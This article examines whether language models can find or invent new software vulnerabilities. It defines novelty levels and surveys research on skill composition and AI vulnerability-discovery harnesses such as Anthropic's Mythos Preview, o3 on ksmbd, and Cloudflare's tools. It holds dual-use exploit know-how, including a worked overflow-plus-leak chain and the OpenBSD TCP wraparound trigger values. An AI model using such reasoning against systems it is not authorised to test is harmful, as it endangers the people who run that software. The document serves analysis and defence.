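# Can language models produce new software vulnerabilities? Recombined knowledge and the record of AI-assisted discovery

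## What is a software vulnerability, and when does one count as new?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid, such as reading another customer's messages or taking over the machine. People have long found such flaws by reading code and running automated tests. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do some of this work. They learn from huge amounts of text, including public source code, bug reports and published accounts of attacks. Can a system trained on existing knowledge find a flaw or devise an attack that nobody knew about?

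The answer affects how much warning people who run software get, because prompt updating protects them only against flaws that somebody has already reported and fixed. It also affects how much reassurance people who write software can take from years of testing. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced twelve previously unknown flaws, and a passage in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* credits all twelve to an AI system from the company AISLE. In April Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it had used Claude Mythos Preview to identify thousands of previously unknown flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser. The significance of such claims depends on what kind of newness they involve, since an unknown example of a familiar mistake is much less novel than a mistake nobody had thought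 of.

### One missing check

Suppose a small chat server sets aside 64 bytes of memory for each user's display name. When a user changes her name, her computer sends the new name and a number stating its length, and the server copies that many bytes into the space. The programmer forgot to make the server check that the number is 64 or less. For years this causes no trouble, because the ordinary chat app doesn't allow long names. Then someone sends an 80-byte name without using the app, and the last 16 bytes overwrite whatever the server keeps next to the name.

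The missing check is the vulnerability. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, and its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a breach of an "explicit or implicit security policy". The policy here was implicit, because nobody wrote down that users may not alter the server's memory, but everyone relied on it. If the extra bytes had always landed on unused space, the missing check would have been an ordinary bug, since the same rules advise against counting conditions with no security effect.

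An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve a forbidden effect. Here it would be a name whose last 16 bytes change the setting that marks its sender as an administrator. Many vulnerabilities never get a working exploit.

The flaw is a zero-day as long as the server's maintainers don't know about it. Definitions of the term differ, however. Anthropic's announcement describes zero-days as flaws unknown to the software's developers, while its technical companion, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes them as bugs not previously known to exist. One can ask the maintainers whether they knew of a flaw, but nobody can verify that it was unknown to everyone, because a criminal group or an intelligence service may have kept it secret for years. CERT/CC, which has long coordinated vulnerability reports,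 avoids the term in its disclosure guidance.

Suppose a researcher reports the missing check privately and publishes it only after the maintainers release a corrected version, which is called coordinated disclosure. The flaw receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue, and becomes an n-day, a flaw that has been disclosed and patched but is still open on every server whose owner has not updated. Carlini and colleagues consider n-days in some ways more dangerous, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

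The missing check also belongs to a vulnerability class, or general type of flaw, commonly called buffer overflow. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists these types in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where the matching entry is "Out-of-bounds Write". OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that CWE numbers identify types of flaw, unlike CVE numbers, which each identify a specific flaw in one product.

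A primitive is a single, limited ability that an attacker is not supposed to have. Suppose the server's owners turn on a common defence that scatters the program's data across memory at random. The attacker can still write her 16 extra bytes, but she no longer knows what they overwrite, so her primitive is a blind write. Suppose the server also has a second flaw. When asked to repeat a user's name, it sends back as many bytes as the request demands, and the extra bytes reveal where things are in memory. This gives her a read primitive. She can use the read to learn the layout, then use the write to change the right spot. Together they form an exploit chain, which achieves something neither flaw allows alone. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that these two skills, turning vulnerabilities into primitives and combining primitives into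 complete attacks, concerned them most when they tested Mythos Preview.

### Fuzzing, crash detectors and what escapes them

Software testers have used automated tools to find flaws like the missing check since the early 1990s. The main method is fuzzing, which *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed. A fuzzer aimed at the chat server would take a normal name-change message, alter a few bytes, send it, observe the result and repeat this millions of times. According to *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), modern fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer prioritize inputs that reach code no earlier input had reached, which takes them deeper into the program.

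Google's free OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Five months after its launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that it was running 10 trillion test inputs a day across 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs. They classed 264 of those as potential vulnerabilities, so roughly three in four bugs had no evident link to security.

Every fuzzer needs an oracle, an automatic test that distinguishes a real fault from a harmless run. The oldest oracle checks only whether the program crashed, so it misses faults that don't cause a crash. Manès and colleagues point out that an overflow may replace one valid memory address with another, after which the program runs to the end and returns a wrong result. On the chat server, the extra bytes might garble another user's name, and the fuzzer would record a successful run.

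AddressSanitizer closes most of that gap. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues at Google introduced the tool in *AddressSanitizer* (2012). It surrounds each object in memory with a forbidden strip, or redzone, and keeps a map of which memory the program may access, using one byte to describe every eight. The compiler inserts a check against this map before memory accesses. Byte 65 of the oversized name falls in a redzone, so the program stops at the instruction that tries to write it and reports where the error is. When the program releases a piece of memory, the tool marks that memory as forbidden too and delays its reuse. AddressSanitizer slowed programs by 73% on average and more than tripled their memory use, which is tolerable in testing. By the paper's publication, it had found over 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome.

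Serebryany and colleagues claim that AddressSanitizer has no false positives, apart from a few early conflicts that they fixed. An alarm therefore means a real memory error, though it doesn't show that an attacker could use the error. The absence of an alarm doesn't rule out an error, because the tool misses an access that jumps over the redzone into another valid object, and it may miss the use of memory that the program released long before. Many crashes can also come from the same flaw. Manès and colleagues describe a tool that traced millions of Internet Explorer crashes to a single bug, although the usual sorting method had split them into many groups.

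Other vulnerabilities are logic bugs, which Carlini and colleagues define as gaps between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. Suppose only the founder of a room on the chat server is allowed to delete it, but the deletion routine checks only that the user has logged in. Any user can then delete any room. Every memory access is valid and nothing crashes, so a fuzzer could trigger the flaw repeatedly without recording a fault. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* explains that such flaws are hard to detect automatically because telling them from legitimate behaviour requires knowledge of the business rules, and the operations involved produce no clear error.

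Fuzzers can find some of these flaws. *Hyperfuzzing* (2023) describes the simplest method, adding a line that crashes the program whenever it enters a bad state. Manès and colleagues also describe comparing two programs that ought to behave alike, and watching the traffic between a website and its database for commands that should not be there. But somebody has to state the rule or supply the second program first. A programmer who thought of adding "crash unless this user is the founder" would probably have written the missing check as well. People and language models can instead look for these flaws by reading code with its purpose in mind, but then no crash confirms the finding. Carlini and colleagues concede that for logic bugs they lose the near-perfect validation that memory errors allow.

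### Four levels of novelty

The lowest level is a **new instance**, an unknown flaw of a known kind. Heartbleed is the best-known example. In 2014 Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently discovered that OpenSSL didn't check the length stated in an incoming message and replied with up to 64 kilobytes of its own memory. This is nearly the same as the chat server's second flaw, and programmers had known the kind for decades. Heartbleed was also one of the most serious flaws of its decade, so a low level of novelty is no guide to how much harm a flaw can do.

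To establish a new instance, the finder needs a demonstration that works on the current version of the software and confirmation from the maintainers that they had no earlier report. The finder must also show that the flaw is separate from those already known. The CVE Program treats two flaws as separate if developers can fix them independently. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE, so a router containing Heartbleed's faulty code is not a new instance. If several teams made the same mistake in their own code, each team's flaw should get its own CVE.

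A **new chain** is an unknown combination of flaws or steps. At a Google contest in 2012 a researcher using the name Pinkie Pie joined six bugs to break out of the sandbox, the enclosure in which Chrome confines web pages. The evidence to ask for is an attack that runs from start to finish against a system with its normal defences on, and that fails when any link is missing. Someone must also have looked for an earlier description of the same combination. The links themselves may be old, and a chain made entirely of n-days can still be new. CVE counts are of no use here, because the CVE Program numbers the separate flaws and has no entry for their combination. (MITRE's "chain" is something else: one mistake that causes the next, as when a miscalculated size leads to an overflow. If the overflow occurs only that way, the pair counts as one vulnerability.)

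Return-oriented programming is an example of a **new technique**, a previously unknown method of attack. By the mid-2000s, operating systems had begun to block the execution of code that attackers had inserted into a program's data. In 2007, the computer scientist Hovav Shacham showed that attackers could instead chain together short fragments of the program's own instructions. Attackers had already been reusing whole functions, but Shacham showed that fragments were enough to perform almost any computation.

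Establishing that a technique is new requires proof that it works on flaws of unrelated origin. Specialists who know the earlier literature must also find no description of it there, though they can never be quite certain that none exists. CVE counts can't establish novelty here either, because the CVE Program advises against treating the bypass of an inherently imperfect defence as a vulnerability.

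The rarest level is a **new class**, a previously unknown kind of flaw. In December 1998 Jeff Forristal, writing under a pseudonym in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, described how websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command let the visitor write part of the command. Security researchers later found this flaw, SQL injection, in many unrelated sites, and it now has its own CWE entry. A flaw belongs to a new class if no existing CWE entry fits it and other people find the same kind of flaw in unrelated programs. Finding those other cases takes time, so a claim made in the week of discovery can only be provisional.

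Whether a vulnerability counts as new depends on how finely we classify weaknesses. MITRE arranges them from broad "pillars", such as Incorrect Calculation, down to "variants" tied to a particular language or technology. Almost no flaw would be new at the pillar level, while any new programming language may bring new variants. It makes sense to judge novelty at the "base" level in between, where a description is specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the flaw.

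### Two senses of "produce"

Producing a vulnerability can mean discovering one that is already in the code or creating a new one. Carlini and colleagues describe a case in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that shows the difference. A programmer made a mistake in 2003 that was harmless until a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Mythos Preview discovered the vulnerability some sixteen years later, but the people who wrote and reorganised the code had created it.

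The second sense covers more than careless programming. CERT/CC notes that vulnerabilities can arise anywhere from a system's design to its deployment. A coding assistant that leaves out a length check creates one without anybody looking for it. A vulnerability can also appear in unchanged code. The CVE Program's rules allow for new vulnerabilities, and even new types, that come from changes in the world, such as faster computers that make old encryption methods insecure.

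New attack techniques work in much the same way. After 2007, much software was less safe than its owners had reason to think, although nobody had changed its code. A model that finds a thousand old overflows adds no flaws to the world's software. But a single new technique devised by a model could endanger many programs, even if the model found no new flaws.

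## Can recombining known techniques yield a new danger?

A language model learns from what people have already written, so the main reason to expect anything new from one is that it may put old pieces together in new ways. Set out as an argument:

1. Language models have learned many published attack techniques.
2. They can combine techniques in ways that never occur in their training data.
3. Some combinations are harmful even though people already knew every part.
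4. So a model can produce a new danger without learning a secret or inventing a new part.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Even if a model can produce endless unseen combinations, and some unseen combinations are harmful, everything the model produces could still be useless. The argument holds only if the model, or the tools around it, can also pick out the few combinations that work.

In computer security, Carlini and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They describe exploit writing as a mostly mechanical process of chaining well-understood primitives, and they say Mythos Preview applied known techniques to new flaws in new sequences. Similarly, the blog post *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* attributes the models' skill to write-ups of hacking contests, research papers and conference talks. It says the models can now turn a crash into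 a complete attack step by step. The post draws on a talk by "Nicholas", presumably Carlini, so it isn't fully independent support.

Arora and Goyal (2023) made a more general form of this argument earlier, in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They argued that models can become competent at combinations of skills that never appeared together in their training text. The paper is about understanding language and doesn't cover attacks on software.

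### Five million chains

Suppose an attacker knows 50 primitives and wants to use four different ones in a row. She can choose from 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 = 5,527,200 chains. Order matters because, on the chat server, she has to read the memory layout before she writes to it. With six steps, there are more than 11 billion chains. People have published only a tiny fraction of these, so a model that strung primitives together at random would nearly always produce a chain that wasn't in its training data.

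Novelty of that kind is useless by itself. Fifty English words also yield 5,527,200 sequences of four different words, nearly all of them gibberish. Most chains of primitives similarly fail because one step doesn't supply what the next needs. We can't infer from the total how many chains work, and for a well-built program the answer may be none. If five worked, an attacker choosing at random would need roughly a million attempts to find one.

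Knowing which primitives can be combined greatly shrinks the search. If only three others could use each primitive's result, at most 50 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 chains would remain, about one in 4,000 of the original number. An oracle that is quick and easy to run also helps, because it lets an attacker test hundreds of wrong guesses with little effort. Exploits tend to have a good oracle because the attacker either ends up with administrator rights or doesn't. So a model doesn't need to be right often, provided that its guesses are much better than random and something tests them automatically.

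### Harmless parts, harmful wholes

An exploit chain joins parts that are already flawed, but joining parts that work properly on their own can also be dangerous. This makes the third premise stronger than it first looks.

Suppose the owners of the chat server install a filter that blocks administrator commands from outside. Every message states its length, but there is no rule for messages that state two different lengths. The filter uses the first number and the server uses the second. An attacker can then send data that the filter reads as one long, harmless message and the server reads as a short message followed by an administrator command. Either program would be safe if the other read messages the same way.

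In 2005 researchers at the security company Watchfire described this problem in web servers and called it HTTP request smuggling. The company Bluebox disclosed a related flaw in Android in 2013. If an app's package contained two files with the same name, the code that checked the developer's signature read one copy and the code that installed the app used the other, so a tampered app could pass as genuine.

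In 1987 Daryl McCullough proved a more general result about noninterference, a security property requiring that nothing secret users do affects what public users can see. He showed that two systems can each have a version of this property and lose it when someone connects them. In a simplified form of his example, a machine receives secret messages, sends out others at random, and publicly reports whether the total number of messages it has handled is odd or even. The report reveals nothing about the secret messages, because public users don't know how many random ones the machine sent.

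Two such machines can be connected so that each sends all its random messages to the other, and secret messages from outside reach only machine A. If *s* messages pass between the machines and *x* arrive from outside, A counts *s* + *x* and B counts *s*. Anyone who compares the two public reports learns whether *x* is odd or even, which is information about secret activity. McCullough also proposed a stricter property that does survive connection, but because security need not carry over from parts to whole, somebody has to check the whole.

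The same thing happens inside single programs. The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe, 27 years old when Mythos Preview found it, was in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code failed to check the start of a range of numbers in an incoming message, which was normally harmless. Another step would crash the machine, but only if a number was both below a certain limit and above a higher one, which would normally be impossible. A reviewer who looked at either piece alone could reasonably have dismissed it. But because of the missing check, an attacker could send a number so far out of range that the computer's fixed-size arithmetic wrapped around and made both comparisons true.

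### Do models combine skills, or only store them?

The premise with the most research behind it is that models can combine what they've learned in ways they haven't seen, though nearly all of that research is outside security. Arora and Goyal began by noting that 10,000 skills can form about 400 trillion sets of four, far more than any body of text could illustrate. They argued that a model that can handle even a tenth of those sets must have learned to handle many it never saw.

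Arora and Goyal also predict that language models can combine more skills as they grow. When a model and its training data both grow tenfold, the model's avoidable errors in predicting text fall by about half. Under their assumptions, each halving doubles the number of skills the model can combine at a given level of competence. A model that handles single skills well would handle pairs equally well after it and its data grow tenfold, and sets of four after they grow a hundredfold. They assume that texts mix skills at random, and their proof covers only text that resembles the training data. An attack on an unusual program may not resemble that data.

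*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests how well language models combine known skills. It uses a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each task, a model is given a few skills and one topic, all chosen at random, and must write a short passage on the topic that shows every skill. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to complete a four-skill task. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, earned full marks on 36% of five-skill tasks and 29% of six-skill tasks, counting the best of three answers. In the strictest version, which left out common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer named outright, those figures fell to 12% and 8%. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its grades.

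Were those passages really new? Yu and colleagues estimated how often a precedent could exist. In a large public collection of text, a less common skill appeared in at most 1.44% of sentences on average and a topic in at most 0.22%, and the collection held at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the expected number of precedents for a task with *k* skills is at most

0.0144^*k* × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000.

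This gives about 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six. At most 7% of five-skill tasks therefore had a precedent, but GPT-4 solved 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have been new combinations. If GPT-4 had trained on twice as many sentences, the five-skill bound would rise to 14% and the argument would fail. The six-skill result would hold even with a much larger increase. Both results depend on skills occurring independently, which the researchers could verify only for pairs.

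Models also seem able to learn combining as a separate skill. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained small models on passages that combined up to three literary and rhetorical skills, then tested them on skills from other categories, such as logic and physical knowledge. One model's success rate at combining three of these unfamiliar skills rose from 4% to 37%, but its success rate with five reached only 2%.

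Models did worse on long sequences of exact steps. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3, an older model, was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. This was partly because errors compound. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes twenty steps without a mistake in only 36% of attempts.

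This is a serious objection to a model writing a long exploit in one go, but attackers rarely have to work that way. If they can test each step before starting the next, the same 95% system needs about 21 tries to finish all twenty steps. Dziri and colleagues recommended combining models with methods that plan and refine their output. Their result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability, though the arithmetic still applies when the intermediate steps can't be tested.

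More recently, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has mastered the parts will combine them unprompted. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, they trained small open models by rewarding correct final answers. Some models trained on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, and others on whole sequences of operations. Training on single operations did little for sequences, whereas training on sequences helped with both. The gap was widest on tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. Models trained on single operations performed those operations almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the full task soon fell to nearly zero. An exploit that uses information leaked through one flaw to aim a memory write through another has the same branching structure.

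*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar limit. Its models learned to solve chains of three to five mathematical sub-problems only if their earlier training had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, further practice brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each sub-problem. However, Yuan and colleagues found that models could learn to combine skills they already had, and *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with its own findings.

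A model trained to combine skills can often handle longer combinations, or ones missing from its training. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The experimenters removed every expression of the form A/B + C from training, along with all its four-number extensions, and the model still learned to produce them.

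*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on mathematics problems improved three abilities in language models, using a distinction from the philosopher Margaret Boden's work on creativity. The models improved clearly at applying a familiar method to harder problems, only somewhat at merging two methods they had learned separately, and hardly at all at abandoning a familiar method when a problem needed a different kind of solution. These abilities correspond loosely to finding a new instance, building a new chain and devising a new technique. The trained models were open Qwen models from mid-2025, so the results don't show the limits of late-2026 systems.

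Together these experiments suggest that techniques have to appear in combination somewhere in a model's training. Published security material is full of such combinations, which is bad news for defenders. A contest write-up typically goes through an entire attack and explains why the first step made the second possible. If *The AIpocalypse* is right that models learned from countless such write-ups, they had the sort of examples that the models in *Select and Improve* needed. This inference extends results from small models to large ones and from mathematics to security, so it explains how models could have learned to chain attacks but doesn't prove that they did.

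### What a zero-day rules out

A model that exploits a published flaw may only be repeating what was in its training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs published by others. They therefore turned to zero-days, flaws nobody knew about, arguing that a model's discovery of one can't come from its training data and "must be genuine". For the same reason, Cheng and colleagues tested models on twelve attacks that came to light after the models' training data ended. The attacks were against smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency.

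The argument is a good reason to doubt that a model recalled the particular flaw. But maintainers may not know about a flaw that someone described in a forgotten forum post, or that another project fixed in its own copy of the same code. Either the post or the fix could be in the training data. This is unlikely to explain thousands of finds, but it could explain some, so it is worth searching for earlier descriptions of the flaw in any single striking case.

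The argument doesn't rule out recall of the *pattern*. Thousands of bug reports describe a program that copies data without checking the length, and a model trained on them may recognise the missing check in a chat server it has never seen. It would then have found a new case of a known kind of flaw, much as a doctor does when she diagnoses measles in a new patient. Finding the OpenBSD flaw took more than recognising one pattern. Missing range checks, writes through empty pointers and arithmetic that wraps around are all textbook faults, but the model had to see that the three combined in a single piece of code. This supports the claim that models combine known ideas in unseen ways, but it doesn't show that they can do without the known ideas.

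One could test this by removing every example of a vulnerability class from the training data and checking whether the model still finds flaws of that class, much as the Countdown experiment held back a family of sums. Removing every example would be difficult. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a model could reconstruct censored knowledge from hints scattered across many documents. They trained GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". No statement identified the place, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. Afterwards the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning.

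Deleting every account of an attack technique might likewise leave enough clues for a model to work it out. The city experiment is weaker evidence that models can infer what no human knows, because the model saw about 5,000 distances for each hidden city, all pointing to a place it already knew under another name. There is no comparable set of clues to an attack nobody has thought of. Treutlein and colleagues also call the ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models have to learn complex structures.

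### Interpolation and the human record

Sceptics can accept everything so far and still say that models only interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen. A strong version of this claim holds that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training data. Arora and Goyal attribute it to the "stochastic parrots" view, named after a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Dziri and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for a weaker version. They traced the models' correct answers partly to training examples with the same intermediate calculations, and concluded that the models were matching fragments of earlier solutions and had not learned a general method.

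Carlini and colleagues reply that most people who find and exploit vulnerabilities also reuse known classes of flaw rather than invent techniques. This seems right as a point about danger, since Heartbleed was a textbook mistake too. But on novelty, they defend only the claim that models can produce new instances and chains, and leave open whether models can produce a new technique or class.

The parts of return-oriented programming were public for years before anyone fully combined them. In 1996 a widely read article in *Phrack* explained how an overflow could change where a program goes when it finishes a function. The next year a researcher known as Solar Designer showed how to send the program into one of its own library functions, so the attacker needed no code of her own. Programmers also knew that instructions on common Intel processors vary in length, so a processor that starts in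 the middle of one instruction will read a different one. In 2005 Sebastian Krahmer used short pieces of existing code to set up the values a function needed.

In 2007 Shacham combined these and built whole attacks from fragments. Each fragment ends with a return instruction, and the attacker's list of addresses determines where the program goes next, so the list acts as a program. Defenders had wrongly assumed that an attacker needed to bring in new code to produce new behaviour.

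Here, recombining known parts produced a new technique, but a valuable combination can be hard to see. Ten years passed between Solar Designer's post and Shacham's paper, and although thousands of capable people had access to the parts, hardly anyone saw what combining them would do. Shacham arguably added a new part as well, the insight that ordinary code already contains a complete toolkit for the attacker. A model that only fills gaps might have assembled the same fragments for one exploit without noticing that the method was general. Finding out whether models can take that further step requires experiments on inventing techniques, because neither the number of possible combinations nor the discovery of zero-days can settle it.

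## How does a language model search for an unknown flaw?

Language models look for flaws much as human researchers do. They read code, guess where something could go wrong, and run the program to check. How well this works depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, divides the work and checks the results.

### One agent per file

Anthropic's harness for Mythos Preview is simple, and Carlini and colleagues had already used it with earlier models. They put the target program and its source code in a container isolated from the internet and other systems. They then ask the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins may get a 5.

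Next they start many agents, which are copies of the model that can run commands and react to the results. They give each agent a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones, and a paragraph of instructions that amounts to "find a security vulnerability in this program". Using different files makes it less likely that hundreds of agents will report the same flaw.

On the chat server, one agent would get the file that handles name changes. It might notice that nothing limits the length of a name, start a copy of the server with AddressSanitizer, and send it an 80-byte name. If the server stopped with a memory error, the guess would be right. If not, the agent could use a debugger to see why, revise its guess and try again. It would finish by reporting either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that triggers the flaw and steps to reproduce it.

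Finally, a new agent reads each report and judges whether the flaw is "real and interesting". For memory errors, AddressSanitizer has usually confirmed that the flaw is real, so the new agent is most useful for discarding real but trivial flaws, such as one that affects one user in a million under unusual conditions. Carlini and colleagues say the model found nearly all the flaws without human help after the first instruction, though people chose the targets, and human experts check the most serious reports before the maintainers see them.

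### How a number can be both below 1000 and above 2000

This kind of search found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to arrive complete and in order. The sending computer numbers every byte, and the receiving computer reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. The sender keeps a list of "holes", the ranges it has sent but the receiver hasn't confirmed. When a report arrives, OpenBSD deletes any hole that the report fills. If the report reveals a gap beyond the highest byte confirmed so far, OpenBSD also adds a new hole to the end of the list.

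Suppose the list contains a single hole starting at byte 1000, and the highest confirmed byte is 2000. A report has to start at or below 1000 and extend past the hole's end to delete the hole, but it has to start above 2000 to add a new one, so no ordinary report can do both.

But TCP's byte numbers have only 32 bits, so after 4,294,967,295 they return to 0, like the hours on a clock. On a clock, we can tell whether one hour comes before another by taking the shorter way round. By that rule, seven o'clock is five hours before twelve and five hours after two, even though two comes after twelve. An attacker can create the same contradiction by choosing a byte number about halfway round from the real ones.

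OpenBSD compared two byte numbers by subtracting one from the other and treating the result as a signed 32-bit number. Any result from 2^31 (2,147,483,648) upwards then counts as negative. If the attacker's report starts at 1500 + 2^31, or 2,147,485,148, the two comparisons give:

- 2,147,485,148 − 1000 = 2,147,484,148, which the computer reads as −2,147,483,148. The result is negative, so the start counts as below 1000.
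- 2,147,485,148 − 2000 = 2,147,483,148. The result is positive, so the start counts as above 2000.

OpenBSD therefore deletes the only hole and then tries to attach a new one to it. Because the old hole is gone, the system writes through a null pointer and crashes.

The missing check on the start of the range was one of two small errors, and correcting either would have prevented the crash. The other was in the step that adds a hole, which did not check whether the list still contained one. The subtraction was sound for real byte numbers, which are always close together.

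The small number of starting values that work may also explain how random testing could miss the flaw for so long. In this example, there are only 1,000, from 2^31 + 1000 to 2^31 + 1999. A fuzzer choosing starting values at random would pick one of them about once in 4.3 million attempts, and even then the attempt would succeed only if the list held a single hole that the report covered. Someone who understands the comparison can calculate a working value directly.

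The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

### Why run the same search many times?

An experiment with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, shows how much repetition can help a search. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Sean Heelan describes testing the model on ksmbd, a file-sharing server built into Linux. He had already found a flaw there himself, in which the server sometimes released its record of a user during login and then kept using it. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw, told it to look for this type of mistake, and asked the same question 100 times. The model had no tools and could only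 read the code.

o3 found the flaw in 8 of the 100 runs. In 66 it reported no flaw, and Heelan counted 28 false reports (the figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off). If each run has probability *p* of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.08, 28 runs give a 90% chance of finding the flaw. The 8% is a rough estimate, because eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. Over that range, the number of runs needed would vary from 15 to nearly 60.

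Repeated runs also produce more false reports. At Heelan's rates, 28 runs would produce about two correct reports and eight false ones, and somebody would have to tell them apart. It is therefore very important that agents can now run the program and test their own guesses.

Heelan then supplied much more of the server's code, about 12,000 lines, and ran the experiment another 100 times. o3 found the known flaw only once. At that rate, it would take 230 runs to have a 90% chance of finding it. But the other reports included a flaw Heelan hadn't known about. When a user logs off, the server releases its record of that user even if a second connection to the same session is still using it. Heelan estimates that there were about 50 useless reports for every useful one.

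The flaw was a new instance of a known class, closely related to the first flaw because both involved the same record. Heelan, an expert, still learned from it that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, because the fix ignored the possibility of a second connection. He went back to o3's earlier reports and saw that some contained the same mistake and others did not.

The drop from eight successes to one shows why Anthropic gives each agent a single file. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its performance can fall well before the window is full. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, first tried having one coding agent search a whole codebase. The company estimates that a single session on 100,000 lines of code usefully covers perhaps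 0.1% of them before the window fills. The agent's software then compresses the earlier text and may lose findings.

A month later, Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reported that a single run of its early auditing tool found only about half the flaws that several runs found together, and that the flaws a single run found tended to be simpler. Repetition has limits, though. The formula assumes independent runs, but copies of one model may all miss the same flaw, and more runs won't help if the model cannot recognise it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed Heelan's known flaw in all 100 runs. Cloudflare addresses this by switching between models, because each finds a different share of the flaws in the same code.

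### Other ways to narrow the search

Variant analysis starts from a flaw that someone has already fixed. Programmers who made a mistake once may have made it elsewhere, and a patch often corrects only the place where someone noticed the problem. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep project gave a model recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related problems that the changes hadn't fixed. The model found a previously unknown memory flaw. A patch removes much of the guesswork because it shows what kind of mistake to look for and often roughly where. But the method finds only flaws related to known ones.

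A model can also write a fuzzing program to generate the guesses. To fuzz a function deep inside a program, someone has to write a small test program that sets up the data the function expects. This is tedious by hand, and Google's OSS-Fuzz has used language models for it since 2023. In an article on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, Niels Provos describes having Claude Opus 4.6 write a fuzzer for the faulty OpenBSD function. Within seconds, the fuzzer narrowed the trigger to two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion. The number of values that work depends on the distance between the hole's start and the highest confirmed byte. A fuzzer aimed at the right function can find a value that random traffic would almost never contain.

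Other researchers use a conventional code scanner to choose what the model reads. Tellier and Vincent (2026), in *The Augmented Auditor*, use CodeQL, which turns source code into a database that researchers can search, for example for every path by which a visitor's text reaches a dangerous command. CodeQL sometimes returns hundreds of paths, and the model then checks which are real flaws. Sam Pizzey of the security company Intruder describes a similar system in TechInformed. He applied it to 200 leading WordPress plugins, and without human help it found and exploited an SQL injection flaw in one with more than 300,000 users. Another researcher found the same flaw independently.

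Using a scanner to select code for the model saves money, but the model never sees code that the scanner's rules leave out. Cloudflare gave its agents access to a scanner called Semgrep and let them decide when to use it, and in a month they didn't use it once. Instead, they read the code and ran it. Their findings improved most when they had a sandbox where they could compile pieces of a program and try to crash them.

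Many logic bugs don't cause a crash, and none of these methods solves that problem. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, built a tool that divides the search for flaws among specialised agents. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*, the first agent works out what kind of software it is and what might threaten it, and a human reviews the result. Other agents then search every file for places where outside input enters the program. For each place, they collect the relevant code, such as permission checks, which may be spread across many files.

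Two kinds of agent then look for flaws. Infobae's *Google publica la arquitectura del sistema de IA multigente* (2026) reports that one kind examines access control, looking for actions where the program checks no permission or checks the wrong user's permission. On the chat server, it should detect that any logged-in user can delete a room. The other kind follows data through the program to see whether a visitor's text can end up in a database command or a file name.

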